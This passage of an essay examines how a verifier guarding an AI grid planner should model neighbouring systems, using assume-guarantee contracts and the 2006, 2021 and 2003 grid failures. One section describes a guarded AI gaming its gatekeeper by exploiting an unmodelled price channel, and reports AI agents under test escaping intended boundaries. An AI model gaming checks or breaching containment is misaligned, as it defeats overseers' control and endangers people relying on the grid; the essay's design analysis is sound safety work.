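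The setup assumes that the controller can't influence its environment. This is true of the weather but not of an electricity market, where traders respond to what the operator does.

Neither theorem gives a gatekeeper a reason to model the inside of its neighbours. Conant and Ashby give a separate reason to look beyond the interface, which is to act sooner. In their example, a cow generates more heat when its blood cools, but a cold wind on its skin can trigger the same response before the blood cools. Similarly, an operator who sees a storm approaching wind farms can start other power plants before the frequency falls. The operator needs outside data for this, in the form of a forecast, but can leave modelling the atmosphere to the forecaster.

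### Proving each system separately

A gatekeeper should rely on a limit on a neighbour's behaviour only as far as it has reason to believe the limit holds. In assume-guarantee reasoning, that reason is a separate proof that the neighbour stays within the limit. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who proposed it in 1985 for checking large systems one component at a time. The same method could be applied to a grid and a gas network.

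1. The grid's verifier assumes that gas reaches the power stations at a pressure of at least 50 bar, and proves that the grid is safe if it does.
2. The gas company proves that it can deliver 50 bar, on assumptions of its own, such as a limit on how much gas the stations draw.
3. Somebody checks that the two proofs fit together, so that each assumption follows from the other party's guarantee or from an accepted assumption about the outside world.

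Computer scientists call each party's pair of statements a contract, made up of an assumption A about what the party receives and a guarantee G about what it delivers. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a party as fulfilling its contract if G holds whenever A does. If the power stations draw more gas than the contract allows, the gas company no longer has to meet its guarantee, and the grid's proof no longer applies.

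The gas company can change its network without upsetting the grid's proof, provided that its new contract is at least as good as the old one. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the test. Treat A and G as the sets of behaviour that they permit. The new contract (A₂, G₂) can replace the old one (A₁, G₁) if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

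In other words, the company must still tolerate everything it tolerated before, and what it delivers must be no worse. A company that promises 55 bar instead of 50 under the same conditions meets this requirement, so the gatekeeper can keep its old proof even if the company has replaced every pipe.

Contracts can also remove the need to model a neighbour's neighbours. When two parties combine their contracts, the joint guarantee is that both guarantees hold. The joint assumption is that the outside world behaves so that both original assumptions hold whenever both guarantees do. This assumption leaves out anything that one party reliably supplies to the other. Software can calculate the joint contract by eliminating the variables that pass only between the two parties. A telecoms company that relies on the grid could then use a single contract about its electricity supply, which need not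 mention gas pressure.

Power networks already use agreements of this kind. Connection rules commonly require a generator to stay connected during a voltage dip, as long as the dip stays within stated limits on depth and duration. The operator can then plan for a short circuit without knowing how the generator's electronics work. If a dip exceeds those limits, the generator is allowed to disconnect, so the operator has to keep dips within them.

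Capucci and Myers give two conditions that each system must meet. First, if it is in a safe state now and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state must also be safe. Second, whenever it is in a safe state, its output must satisfy the guarantee. In symbols, with s for the state, i for the input, u for the rule that produces the next state and v for the rule that produces the output:

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

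φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

In Capucci and Myers's notation, φ marks the safe states, α the permitted inputs and γ the guaranteed outputs. They also state that connected systems are safe together when the systems' guarantees, combined with the assumption about the outside, imply every assumption that the individual systems make. The work, which ARIA funded, is abstract mathematics and leaves practical tools to future research. It is evidence that the logic is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone can apply it to a national grid.

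### When two systems depend on each other

The gas example becomes harder if electric compressors maintain the pipeline pressure, because the grid then needs gas and the gas network needs electricity. Suppose the grid's engineers prove that the compressors have power if the pressure is adequate, and the gas company's engineers prove that the pressure is adequate if the compressors have power. Together, the proofs show only that either both systems work or neither does. Both proofs could be correct even during a blackout with empty pipelines, because neither proof's condition would hold.

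Engineers can make such circular proofs valid by having each promise rely only on an earlier period, so that no promise relies on itself. Pipelines store gas, so the gas company may be able to prove that pressure will be adequate during the next half hour if the compressors have power during this one. The grid's engineers prove that the compressors will have power during the next half hour if the pressure is adequate during this one. If both systems work during the first half hour, they will therefore work during the second, the third, and so on.

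Capucci and Myers's conditions have this order built in. A system's guarantee depends only on its present state, and its input affects only its next state. If all the systems are in safe states now, their guarantees hold. Together with the assumption about the outside, these guarantees satisfy every system's assumptions, so their next states are also safe.

The argument needs a safe starting point, so it gives no assurance after a blackout. The operator then needs a separate plan that begins with power stations that can start without outside electricity. The argument also needs the delay to be real. If a compressor's protection switches it off within milliseconds of a voltage dip, a proof that works in half-hour steps may miss the dip.

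### Three ways to cover a shortfall

A plan can fail verification because the limits a gatekeeper assumes for neighbouring systems are too loose. Suppose a guarded AI proposes an evening plan for a grid with 1,500 megawatts of reserve. The gatekeeper's world model allows for three sudden losses. Market trading could cut imports by up to 1,000 megawatts, a change in the weather could remove up to 800 megawatts of wind power, and a telecoms fault could disconnect up to 400 megawatts of remotely controlled batteries. The model doesn't rule out all three happening at once, so the verifier has to allow for a loss of 2,200 megawatts. The plan fails because that is 700 megawatts more than the reserve.

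If the operator bought another 700 megawatts of reserve, the grid could cover every combination of losses within the stated limits. The gatekeeper would learn nothing new about its neighbours, and nobody would gain any power over them. At an invented price of £10 per megawatt per hour, the extra reserve would cost about £61 million a year.

Alternatively, designers could model the market and the weather together, and try to prove that their worst cases can't coincide. When the wind drops, the domestic price of electricity tends to rise, which normally attracts imports. Suppose the designers prove that the combined loss of imports and wind power never exceeds 1,100 megawatts. If 800 megawatts of wind power are lost, imports can fall by no more than 300. Adding 400 megawatts for the telecoms fault brings the total to 1,500, and the plan passes with no margin.

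But this proof requires a much larger model, which has to cover how traders respond to prices, as well as the weather and the demand for power on the other side of the border. On an evening that was freezing and windless in both countries, prices would rise in both, and imports could fall at the same time as wind power. The designers would have to show either that such an evening is impossible or that the loss would still stay within 1,100 megawatts. Twenty years of records without a larger loss would be encouraging, but would not prove that the limit will hold.

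The remaining remedy is to make the importer, the company that trades over the cable, keep its swing within 300 megawatts. The worst case is then 300 + 800 + 400 = 1,500 megawatts, and the plan passes. The gatekeeper needs to know only the new limit. The importer has to cover any larger fall from its own batteries or by paying another producer, which moves some of the cost to the importer. This remedy also requires more authority, because somebody must be able to set the limit, check that the importer keeps to it and penalise a breach. The operator might need less legal power if the importer accepted the limit in return for payment, but it would still need a way to enforce the contract.

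| Remedy | Worst case | Reserve needed | World model | Authority | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 700 MW more reserve | 2,200 MW | 2,200 MW | Unchanged | Unchanged | A limit set too low, or reserve that fails |
| Model market and weather jointly | 1,500 MW | 1,500 MW | Larger | Unchanged | A combination that the model leaves out |
| Limit the importer's swing to 300 MW | 1,500 MW | 1,500 MW | Unchanged | Larger | An importer that breaks the limit |

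In some cases the gatekeeper could limit imports using only its veto. If the guarded AI decides how much to import, the gatekeeper can reject any plan that brings in more than 300 megawatts over the cable. The most supply the grid could then lose from the cable is 300 megawatts, provided the flow can't reverse. If independent traders decide, the veto doesn't bind them, and the operator needs some other power or agreement to limit imports.

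The operator could also combine the remedies, for example by holding the importer to a swing of 600 megawatts and buying 300 megawatts of extra reserve. So interdependence doesn't by itself require a larger model or more authority, and the operator can easily avoid both when reserve is cheap. Ammann suggested in her interview with Labenz that designers treat what they don't know as uncertainty at the boundary, which is affordable only if reserve is cheap. When reserve is expensive, the operator has a reason to learn more about its neighbours or to seek more control over them.

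### Whether the growth stops

A gatekeeper that models its neighbours must then decide how to treat their neighbours. Suppose the systems form a chain, and each link passes on 30% of any disturbance. A loss of 1,000 megawatts in the nearest system then reaches the grid as 300 megawatts. The same loss two links away arrives as 90 megawatts, three links away as 27, and four links away as about 8.

The contributions from the third link outward form a shrinking series, whose sum is

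27 + 8.1 + 2.43 + … = 27 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 39 megawatts.

This total holds even if the chain never ends and every system in it loses 1,000 megawatts at once. A designer who can tolerate an error of 50 megawatts can therefore model two systems and add a single allowance of 39 megawatts for the rest. European grid operators use a comparable cut-off, based on influence, to decide which foreign equipment to include.

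The model could shrink further if each neighbouring system were guaranteed to pass on no more than 20%. Everything beyond the nearest system would then contribute at most 40 / (1 − 0.2) = 50 megawatts, and the designer would need to model only one system. The neighbours would have to hold their own reserve to meet that guarantee, and someone would have to make sure that they did.

If the systems branch out, so that each has two neighbours further out, and each link again passes on 30%, the total falls by only 40% from one ring to the next. The designer would have to model seven rings, containing 254 systems, to bring the remainder below 50 megawatts. With three neighbours each, the total falls by only 10% per ring, and the designer would have to model 50 rings. No grid has that many systems around it, so they would have to model everything, accept a larger allowance or prove that the worst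 cases can't coincide.

Disturbances can also return to where they started. A shortage of electricity may stop gas compressors, which reduces the fuel for power stations and makes the shortage worse. Let d be the original disturbance and g the fraction that comes back after one trip round the loop. The total is

d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g), provided that g is less than 1.

At g = 0.5, a loss of 500 megawatts grows to 1,000. At g = 0.8 it grows to 2,500, more than the 2,200 megawatts that would cover every loss in the invented example. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. On a real grid the loss would then grow until something outside the calculation stopped it, such as equipment that cuts off customers.

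Small errors in g matter a lot when g is high. If the true value is 0.85 instead of 0.8, the same 500 megawatts grows to about 3,300. With 1,500 megawatts of reserve, the grid can cover the loss only if g is at most about 0.67. The gatekeeper therefore needs a limit on how strongly the neighbour reacts to the grid, as well as a range for the neighbour's behaviour. For example, the limit could be that each megawatt of electricity shortage removes at most half a megawatt of gas-fired generation.

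Capucci and Myers provide a more general form of this condition for systems that change continuously. They use a Lyapunov function V, a certificate that works like the height of a ball in a bowl: outside disturbances push V up, and the system's own stability brings it down towards zero. Connecting systems can use up some of that stability, in an amount that they call slack, and the slack adds up with each connection. If the slack is a fixed fraction g of V, their condition becomes

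rate of change of V ≤ α − (1 − g)V,

where α measures the outside disturbance. V then settles at or below α / (1 − g) as long as g is less than 1, which matches the grid calculation. If the connections use up all the stability, the proof fails.

Limiting a proof to a short period can make it possible even when g is 1 or more. At g = 1, a loss of 500 megawatts grows to 1,000 after one trip round the loop and 1,500 after two. If each trip takes an hour because the pipelines store gas, a reserve of 1,500 megawatts gives the operator two hours to restore the compressors' power. If each trip takes a second, the operator has only two seconds, and the proof is of little use.

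### How large a model a verifier can handle

A model with only two neighbouring systems may still be too large for a useful proof. Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI to change this, but gives no figure for grids. There is no fixed number of power lines beyond which a proof becomes impractical, because the difficulty depends so much on what the verifier has to prove.

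Some questions about large grids are easy to answer. In the simplified model that engineers often use for power flows, the flow on each line is a weighted sum of the power entering or leaving the grid at each point. When each of these inputs has its own range, the verifier finds the worst case by setting each one to whichever end of its range increases the flow. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs and lines. The full equations for alternating current are harder because the worst case may lie inside the ranges, so the verifier has to search for it or settle for a looser limit.

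The number of possible combinations of failures grows faster than the grid does. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. If one check takes a hundredth of a second on one processor, the single failures take 100 seconds, the pairs nearly six days and the groups of three about 53 years. Engineers can shorten this by using many processors and discarding combinations that are clearly harmless, but a gatekeeper that has to approve an action within minutes can't check every combination.

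Cascading failures are harder still, because protection devices switch equipment off as the failure spreads. Forty devices that can each be open or closed have about 1.1 trillion combinations. If contracts let engineers split the grid into two regions of 20 devices, each region has about one million combinations, or two million in all. Apart from the question of authority, this reduction is the main attraction of assume-guarantee reasoning.

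Splitting the grid makes each region's proof more conservative, because it must allow for everything the other region's contract permits, including combinations that never occur. Looser contract limits mean more reserve or more rejected plans. A larger joint model could remove some of that waste, but only if the verifier can finish the proof in time.

### How interface assumptions fail

Extreme cold could cut imports, freeze wind turbines and disable telephone masts on the same night. If the operator buys 2,200 megawatts of reserve by adding up the separate worst cases, the plan already allows for them all happening together. But each limit must still hold in extreme cold, and the reserve must keep working. If 300 megawatts of the reserve come from gas-fired plants and the cold interrupts the gas supply, the operator has only 1,900 megawatts to cover a possible loss of 2,200.

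Common causes also make promises less reliable than they look. Suppose each of two neighbours breaks its limit on one day in a thousand. If these failures are independent, both happen on the same day about once in 2,700 years, but if cold spells always cause both together, that happens about once in three years. Capucci and Myers's diagrams can represent a common cause as one outside input connected to two systems. The proof then needs an assumption about that input, such as a minimum temperature, that is strong enough for both systems, and the designers still have to know that the connection exists.

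Neighbours may also change their behaviour. An importer whose supply has never swung by more than 300 megawatts may have had no reason to let it swing further. If the operator reduces its reserve because of that record, shortages become more likely and prices during them may rise, and traders may respond. A contract with a penalty is a better basis for a limit than past behaviour, but only if the penalty exceeds what the importer could gain by breaking the contract.

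A contract covers only the quantities it lists. Suppose the contract between a grid operator and a telecoms company covers the control signals but omits the electricity that the telephone masts use. The operator might cut power to a district to protect the rest of the grid, and in doing so disable the masts it needs to restore supply. Both parties' proofs could be free of errors, and checking them again would not reveal the omission, because the proofs take the list as given.

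A guarded AI makes such omissions more dangerous because it searches for plans that will pass the check. Suppose the gatekeeper's model limits the power that batteries may draw but leaves out their effect on prices. An AI trying to reduce costs might discover that charging thousands of batteries at certain times moves the market in its favour. Traders would respond to the new prices and could overload a line that the AI had never acted on directly. This could happen without any wish to cause harm if the AI's goal rewarded it for the price change. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got past boundaries that their developers meant to be secure and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

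Designers can close some of these channels by restricting what the AI may send. A gatekeeper could accept only a short list of instructions, such as "charge" or "discharge" with an amount and a time, and give the AI no other connection to the outside. Physical and economic channels would stay open, because an instruction that changes the flow of power can also change prices and the load on distant lines. For those channels, designers could limit how much the AI may change at once. If it can shift only 200 megawatts in half an hour, any unexpected effect starts from at most 200 megawatts. With a feedback of 0.8, that could still grow to 1,000 megawatts, and designers cannot measure the feedback through a channel they have not noticed.

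## How European grid operators decide how much of a neighbour to model

Electricity spreads over every available line, regardless of the route a trader has paid for, so when one grid operator switches a line off, the power may move onto another operator's lines. In 2006 more than two dozen operators each ran part of continental Europe's connected grid, and each had to decide how much of the surrounding grid to include in its safety calculations. They had no common definition of how much was enough, and this contributed to a failure on the night of 4 November that year that interrupted supply to more than 15 million households.

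### A ship, a line and two relays

According to UCTE's *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the final report of the grid operators' association, the disturbance began with a shipyard's request to E.ON Netz, which ran the grid in part of northern Germany. The shipyard asked it to switch off the Conneforde–Diele line at 1 a.m. on 5 November so that a ship, the Norwegian Pearl, could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. The neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, checked the plan and found that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. The operators also reduced how much power traders could send from Germany to the Netherlands that night.

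Around noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to move the ship three hours earlier. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed, but it was too late to reduce cross-border trade for the new time, because the auction rules fixed capacity at about 8 a.m. on the day before delivery. E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the change only at 7 p.m. on 4 November, and the forecast it had sent to all the other operators on the evening of 3 November still showed the line in service.

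E.ON Netz switched the line off at 21:39. More than 600 megawatts moved onto another line, from Landesbergen in E.ON's grid to Wehrendorf in RWE's. Each company had a relay at its own end that disconnects the line when the current gets too high, and the two companies had chosen different settings.

| Limit on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line | E.ON end | RWE end |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous capacity of the line | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
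| Highest current the operator accepts | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Current at which the relay disconnects the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

Either relay could disconnect the line, so the real limit was 2,100 amperes. E.ON's dispatchers didn't know about RWE's setting, and their own was 900 amperes higher.

RWE telephoned at 21:41 to warn that its safety limit was 1,795 amperes. The current was still below that, and in further calls over the next ten minutes everyone agreed that the situation was tight. Shortly after 22:00, the flow rose by about 130 megawatts. This was normal, because flows shift when trades and power station schedules change on the hour. At 22:08 RWE asked E.ON Netz to act urgently.

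E.ON's dispatchers decided to join two busbars, the heavy conductors that connect the lines in a substation, at Landesbergen. They expected the current to fall by about 80 amperes but had no time to calculate the effect. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and two seconds later RWE's relay disconnected the line. Other lines overloaded in turn, and within about 15 seconds the cascade had spread through Germany and Austria and the grid was breaking apart.

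### What the operators didn't know

RWE's relay setting is a fact about the interface between the two grids. E.ON Netz needed only that number, not a model of RWE's power stations or customers, but did not use it in the calculation that depended on it. RWE also says that it had supplied the number through a regular exchange of relay settings among the German operators, most recently in September 2003, and that it mentioned the settings again by telephone that night. If so, E.ON Netz already had the data and needed no new authority to obtain it.

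E.ON's staff didn't do that calculation either. The N−1 rule required it, but they relied on experience instead. Unlike most of the other operators, E.ON Netz had no software that repeated the test automatically. UCTE's investigators later ran the test and found that the grid had been insecure for half an hour before it failed. From the moment the ship's line was off, losing either of two other lines in the area would have pushed the current between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf above 2,100 amperes.

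RWE did run an N−1 test just before and just after the switching, and the grid passed. But RWE tested only for failures that its own model covered, which did not include failures inside E.ON's grid. This is the clearest case in the episode for a wider model, because RWE was the more careful of the two companies and still reached the wrong conclusion about the line it shared with E.ON.

An interface assumption could have served the same purpose. For example, E.ON Netz might have guaranteed that no single failure in its grid would push the current on the shared line above 2,000 amperes. RWE could then have ignored the rest of E.ON's network. But E.ON Netz could not have honestly given that guarantee without doing the calculation it had skipped, and RWE had no way to tell whether a neighbour's assurance was based on a computer calculation or a dispatcher's judgement.

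UCTE's account calls for some caution because its committee consisted of representatives of the operators, relied on information they supplied, and carried out no direct audit. ERGEG, a group of European energy regulators, set up its own working group on 7 November to analyse the incident. The disputed part of UCTE's account is small. It concerns who told whom about the relay, and doesn't affect the findings that the two settings differed and that E.ON Netz hadn't run the test.

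### Three islands

The cascade split the grid into three areas with no alternating-current connection between them. The western area, from Portugal to part of Germany, lost almost 9,000 megawatts of imports. Its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds, and automatic devices cut off roughly 17,000 megawatts of demand to stop the fall. The north-eastern area had a surplus of more than 10,000 megawatts, and its frequency rose to about 51.4 hertz. The south-east was short by only about 770 megawatts and didn't have to cut anyone off.

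Effects reached as far as Tunisia, where no sensible rule would have required a dispatcher to model a substation in Lower Saxony. Morocco's connection to Spain tripped on low frequency. Algeria and Tunisia made up part of Morocco's shortage until the link between Morocco and Algeria also tripped. Morocco was then isolated and had to cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand. Algeria and Tunisia now had a surplus, and so much power flowed along a line towards Tunisia that a protection scheme there cut off 31 megawatts of demand.

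Equipment that worked without any such model limited the damage. A device that disconnects customers when the frequency falls to 49 hertz needs only a local measurement, so it works the same way whether the cause is a ship in Germany or a broken generator in Spain. The human operators knew little at the time. A few in the west learned within 10 to 20 minutes that the grid had split between east and west, and most found out only the next day that it had split into three areas. They still reconnected the grid in 38 minutes, after several failed attempts.

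Reserve also helped, but it was far too small for this event. The fastest-acting reserve in all three areas totalled about 3,000 megawatts. In the west it could cover less than a quarter of the initial shortage.

The automatic defences also relied on a wrong assumption about generators. Large power stations had to stay connected until the frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, but many wind farms and small heat-and-power plants were allowed to disconnect at 49.5, and did so when the frequency passed that level. The west lost another 10,900 megawatts of generation, so the devices had to cut off much more demand than the lost imports alone would have required. In the north-east, wind farms at first helped by disconnecting, but then reconnected automatically while the operators were still trying to get rid of the surplus. The extra power overloaded lines in Poland and the Czech Republic and almost caused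 another split.

Most operators had no real-time data on these small generators, which were connected to local distribution networks. Operators lacked information about the networks below their own grids as well as those beside them. A grid gatekeeper with a perfect model of every high-voltage line in Europe would have made the same mistake, because it would still have had no data on the distribution networks.

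### Measuring a neighbour's influence

UCTE already told each operator in its handbook to watch its own grid and the "relevant parts of adjacent systems". Nobody had defined "relevant", so RWE broke no specific rule by leaving out failures in E.ON's grid. The inquiry's first recommendation was to define the term. UCTE also suggested that operators exchange real-time data for at least the first ring of equipment around each grid.

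European grid operators decide which parts of neighbouring grids to model by testing how much those parts influence their own. Counting rings would be simpler but cruder, because a short, heavily used line two rings away can matter more than a minor one next door. Under the System Operation Guideline, a 2017 EU regulation, each operator has an observability area: its own grid and the parts of neighbouring and local grids that it must model and monitor in real time to keep its own grid secure. ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) sets out how operators carry out this part of the guideline. ACER is the EU agency through which national energy regulators cooperate.

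To measure the influence of an outside line, engineers simulate its loss and see how much of its power moves onto a line in the home grid. Let P be the power on the outside line before it fails, and let F and F′ be the flows on the home line before and after. In simplified form,

influence = |F′ − F| / P.

If an outside line carrying 500 megawatts fails and the flow on a home line rises from 600 to 700 megawatts, the outside line's influence is 100/500, or 20%. The engineers repeat the calculation for every home line and keep the highest result. They also repeat it with other equipment out of service, since a line that normally has little influence may have much more during maintenance. The full method also accounts for the lines' capacities, because an extra 100 megawatts is more serious for a line that can carry 300 than for one that can carry 2,000. Other calculations cover effects on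 voltage.

The 2006 investigation contains a real example of this. In the ten minutes before the split, power exchanged between Germany and the Netherlands changed by about 340 megawatts. UCTE calculated that this added about 70 megawatts to the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, about a fifth of the change.

The operator compares the influence of each outside element with two thresholds, which it chooses within permitted ranges. An element above the lower threshold joins the observability area. An element above the higher one also joins the external contingency list, the list of outside failures that the operator has to simulate in its N−1 tests. Suppose an operator chooses thresholds of 10% and 25%, and three lines in a neighbouring grid give these results:

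| Outside line | Power before it fails | Largest change on a home line | Influence | What the home operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 MW | 240 MW | 30% | Models the line and simulates its failure |
| B | 500 MW | 100 MW | 20% | Models the line but needn't simulate its failure |
| C | 400 MW | 12 MW | 3% | Leaves it out |

The operator includes line B in the model, even though it never checks what happens if B fails, because B can affect flows when other lines fail. When line A fails, some of its power may flow over B instead of through the home grid, so a model without B would get the home grid's flow wrong.

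If this rule had existed in 2006, RWE's list would probably have included the two critical lines in E.ON's grid, since UCTE found that losing either one would immediately overload the shared line. The rule would have helped E.ON Netz less, because it didn't run the test at all.

The rule stops boundary creep much as the fading calculation does, by cutting the model off where outside effects become small. A neighbour's neighbour is included only if it affects the home grid, not merely because it affects the neighbour. But the cut-off applies to each element separately, and small influences can add up. Ten outside lines with an influence of 8% each would all fall below the 10% threshold. If each carried 500 megawatts and a storm took out all ten, they could together put roughly 400 megawatts on one home line. N−1 tests don't normally consider ten failures at once, so the omission is reasonable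 for them. A gatekeeper that had to prove safety against severe storms couldn't rely on the same cut-off.

Influence also depends on how the grid is arranged at the time. On the night of the 2006 split, construction work had divided a substation at Borken, in E.ON's grid, so power could no longer pass through it from east to west and other lines had to carry more. A list made for the normal layout might have missed some of the lines that mattered that night, which is one reason to repeat the calculation with equipment out of service.

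The formula also doesn't cover changes in frequency, which hardly weaken with distance, because it measures only flows on lines. European operators handle frequency changes through shared reserve and automatic disconnection, so even on the same grid they model some of their neighbours' effects and only limit others.

### Getting the model from the neighbour

Every operator supplies a model of its own grid, and the models are merged into a common one. This makes an observability area easier to maintain, because no operator has to work out for itself what its neighbours have built. The guideline also requires operators to exchange data on substation layouts, line flows and generator output in their observability areas.

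This makes a wide model much less work than the boundary-creep argument suggests. E.ON's engineers know their own substations, and RWE can use their description without repeating the work. But RWE also inherits their mistakes. In 2006 the operators already exchanged daily forecasts of their grids, and E.ON's forecast showed a line in service that E.ON was about to switch off, so even a perfect calculation based on that forecast would have wrongly included the line.

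A gatekeeper's verifier could show that an action is safe in the merged model, but the guarantee would depend on files from operators in other countries, and some of those files might be hours out of date. The verifier would have to leave a margin for errors or check the files against live measurements.

### The split of January 2021

The grid split again on 8 January 2021, this time into two. Balkan Green Energy News's *How BiH, Croatia, Serbia TSOs reconnected two grid regions* (2021) reports that the split started at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia and lasted from 14:05 to 15:08. First, a protection system disconnected a busbar coupler, a switch that joins two busbars in the same substation, because it was carrying too much current. The power moved to other routes, which overloaded, and a cascade separated south-eastern Europe from the rest of the grid.

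The consequences were far milder than in 2006. The frequency in the north-west fell to 49.74 hertz in about 15 seconds, well above the 49 hertz at which the general disconnection of customers begins, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), a report by Poland's grid operator, PSE. Customers lost 233 megawatts of supply, according to Balkan Green Energy News, compared with about 17,000 in western Europe in 2006.

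The operators' security calculations covered the loss of lines and transformers but not the loss of this coupler. Many grid models represent a substation as a single point where lines meet. That is usually good enough, but it leaves out the coupler and any power that flows from one side of the substation to the other, so an N−1 test on such a model can't simulate the coupler's loss.

The model needed more detail inside a substation. A wider observability area wouldn't have helped, because another operator could have included the whole Croatian grid and still found no busbar coupler in it to test. According to ACER, the operators later proposed adding busbar couplers both to their contingency lists and to the grid models they exchange. The proposal would also have them reassess observability areas and external contingency lists on a matching schedule, so that the two stay consistent. ACER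 was due to decide on it by May 2024.

People arguing about where a model should end can easily overlook the need for more detail inside it. A gatekeeper's designers might spend years deciding which countries to include, then lose the guarantee because the model lacks detail about a switch within their own grid. The number of switches in a substation limits how much detail can be added. Adding it requires no new authority over anyone outside the grid, although neighbours have to receive the improved model.

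CEENERGYNEWS reported that the 2021 incident was handled better than the 2006 split, partly because of the lessons learned then and the binding EU rules that followed. It is plausible that these improved the response, but the milder outcome doesn't prove it, because the frequency never fell far enough to test the main automatic defences. The investigation was broader than in 2006. ENTSO-E's *Swift TSO coordination mitigated the incident* (2021) lists regulators and ACER on the expert panel, alongside the affected operators, the regional security coordinators and ENTSO-E, which had succeeded UCTE as the operators' association.

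The 2021 split shows a failure that the influence rule was never designed to prevent. The rule determines which outside elements an operator must consider, but it can't supply an element that is missing from the data.

### From requests to coordinated actions

In 2006 RWE could warn E.ON Netz and ask for urgent help, but it couldn't give orders. Since July 2005 a contract among the operators had made UCTE's handbook binding, though people often describe European coordination at that time as voluntary. But enforcement was weak. UCTE had only begun a pilot scheme for checking compliance, based on the operators' self-assessments.

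Giving RWE the right to issue orders might not have changed much. Its own test had shown that the grid was secure, so it had little reason to order anything drastic at 21:41, when there was still time. E.ON Netz already had remedies it didn't use. It could pay power stations to change their output, which took at least 15 minutes, and in an emergency German law allowed it to give them direct orders. Between 21:40 and 22:07 its staff saw no immediate need, and after that there was no time. E.ON Netz had the authority to act but didn't know it had to, so the events of 2006 are a much better argument for modelling more of the neighbouring grid than for giving operators more authority.

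UCTE asked for wider powers anyway, mostly over generators. It wanted operators to control generators' output, receive their schedules in advance and get live data on small plants at least once a minute. It also wanted small plants to stay connected through the same frequency and voltage disturbances as large ones. Operators had assumed that generators would stay connected, but many hadn't, so they now wanted the law to require it.

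Authority over neighbouring operators grew more slowly. In the years after the split, groups of operators set up joint companies to run security calculations for whole regions and advise the operators' control rooms. The 2017 guideline made these regional services compulsory, but a national operator could still turn down a recommended measure if it gave reasons.

Regulation 2019/943 replaced these bodies with Regional Coordination Centres, which were to start work by July 2022. The centres issue recommendations on most of their tasks, such as forecasting shortages, sizing reserves and planning maintenance, and an operator that departs from a recommendation must justify its decision. For calculating how much capacity is available for cross-border trade and analysing the security of the regional grid, the centres instead issue coordinated actions, which operators must carry out.

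For example, a centre might find that a line in one country will overload tomorrow afternoon if another line fails. It could tell an operator in the next country to adjust a transformer to steer power away from the line at risk. That operator may refuse only if the adjustment would break its own grid's security limits. If it refuses, it must explain why to the centre and the other operators, and the centre may propose another action.

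This exception works rather like a gatekeeper's veto. The national operator can block an action that its own model shows to be unsafe, but it can't refuse one just for being expensive or unpopular. It also sets its own security limits, so it has more discretion than the wording might suggest.

A centre can only make recommendations about when to take lines out of service, so that is all it could do at first if the shipyard repeated its request. If the regional security analysis then showed that the earlier time was dangerous, the centre could issue a coordinated action to deal with the overload. But someone would have to tell the centre about the change, and that step failed in 2006.

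National operators have contested how far this coordination goes. Agence Europe's *Operational security of electricity transmission networks, EU General Court clarifies scope* (2024) reported that PSE challenged ACER's 2020 decision on the methodology for regional security coordination, objecting to its treatment of remedial actions. These are measures operators take to keep a grid within its limits, such as moving generation from one plant to another. The EU's General Court upheld ACER's decision in September 2024. According to IEU Monitoring's *Electricity transmission* (2024), the court found that compulsory coordination doesn't infringe the operators' powers.

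### Models grew further than powers

A European operator today can compel its neighbours to share data but can't order them to act. A regional centre can give operators orders, but only for two tasks, and it can't run the grid in real time. The operators own the centres, so the authority moved to a body they share, and no single operator gained control over another.

In 2006 an operator could pass its security test while checking for hardly any of its neighbour's possible failures. Now it must include every outside element above a threshold, and the merged models cover the whole continental grid. Operators' authority has not expanded to match, so a dispatcher in western Germany still cannot switch lines in Poland.

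Still, the two tasks with binding force both need a regional model. A centre can't order a transformer adjustment in one country to protect a line in another unless it can calculate the effect, and once it can, national operators find it harder to argue that the decision is theirs alone. That fits the last step of the boundary-creep argument. But trade could also explain why these tasks are binding. The EU wanted more electricity to cross borders, and a national operator that could set the available capacity alone could protect its own grid by keeping foreign power out. That gave legislators a reason to bind the operators with or without a better model, and the European record isn't enough to separate the two causes.

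## How blackouts widened the models and powers of North American grid operators

In North America, a regional body can order a grid company to cut off customers within minutes. Europe's Regional Coordination Centres can't, because they don't run the grid in real time. Reforms after a blackout on 14 August 2003 made such orders legally enforceable in North America and also widened the operators' models. This history offers a test of whether operators gain authority because their models widen.

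The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of load and affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The continent had about 140 control areas at the time, each balancing its own supply and demand. Above them, 18 reliability coordinators watched wider regions and coordinated emergencies. FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the control area in northern Ohio, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy and 36 other areas. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the area to the south, under a different coordinator, PJM. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, wrote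 the policies for control areas and coordinators but could not punish anyone for ignoring them.

### The missing line in MISO's model

No operator has a meter on everything, and some readings are wrong or late. A state estimator is software that combines the readings with a model of the network, including which lines are in service, to estimate the voltages and flows that fit best. Contingency analysis then applies the N−1 test to that estimate.

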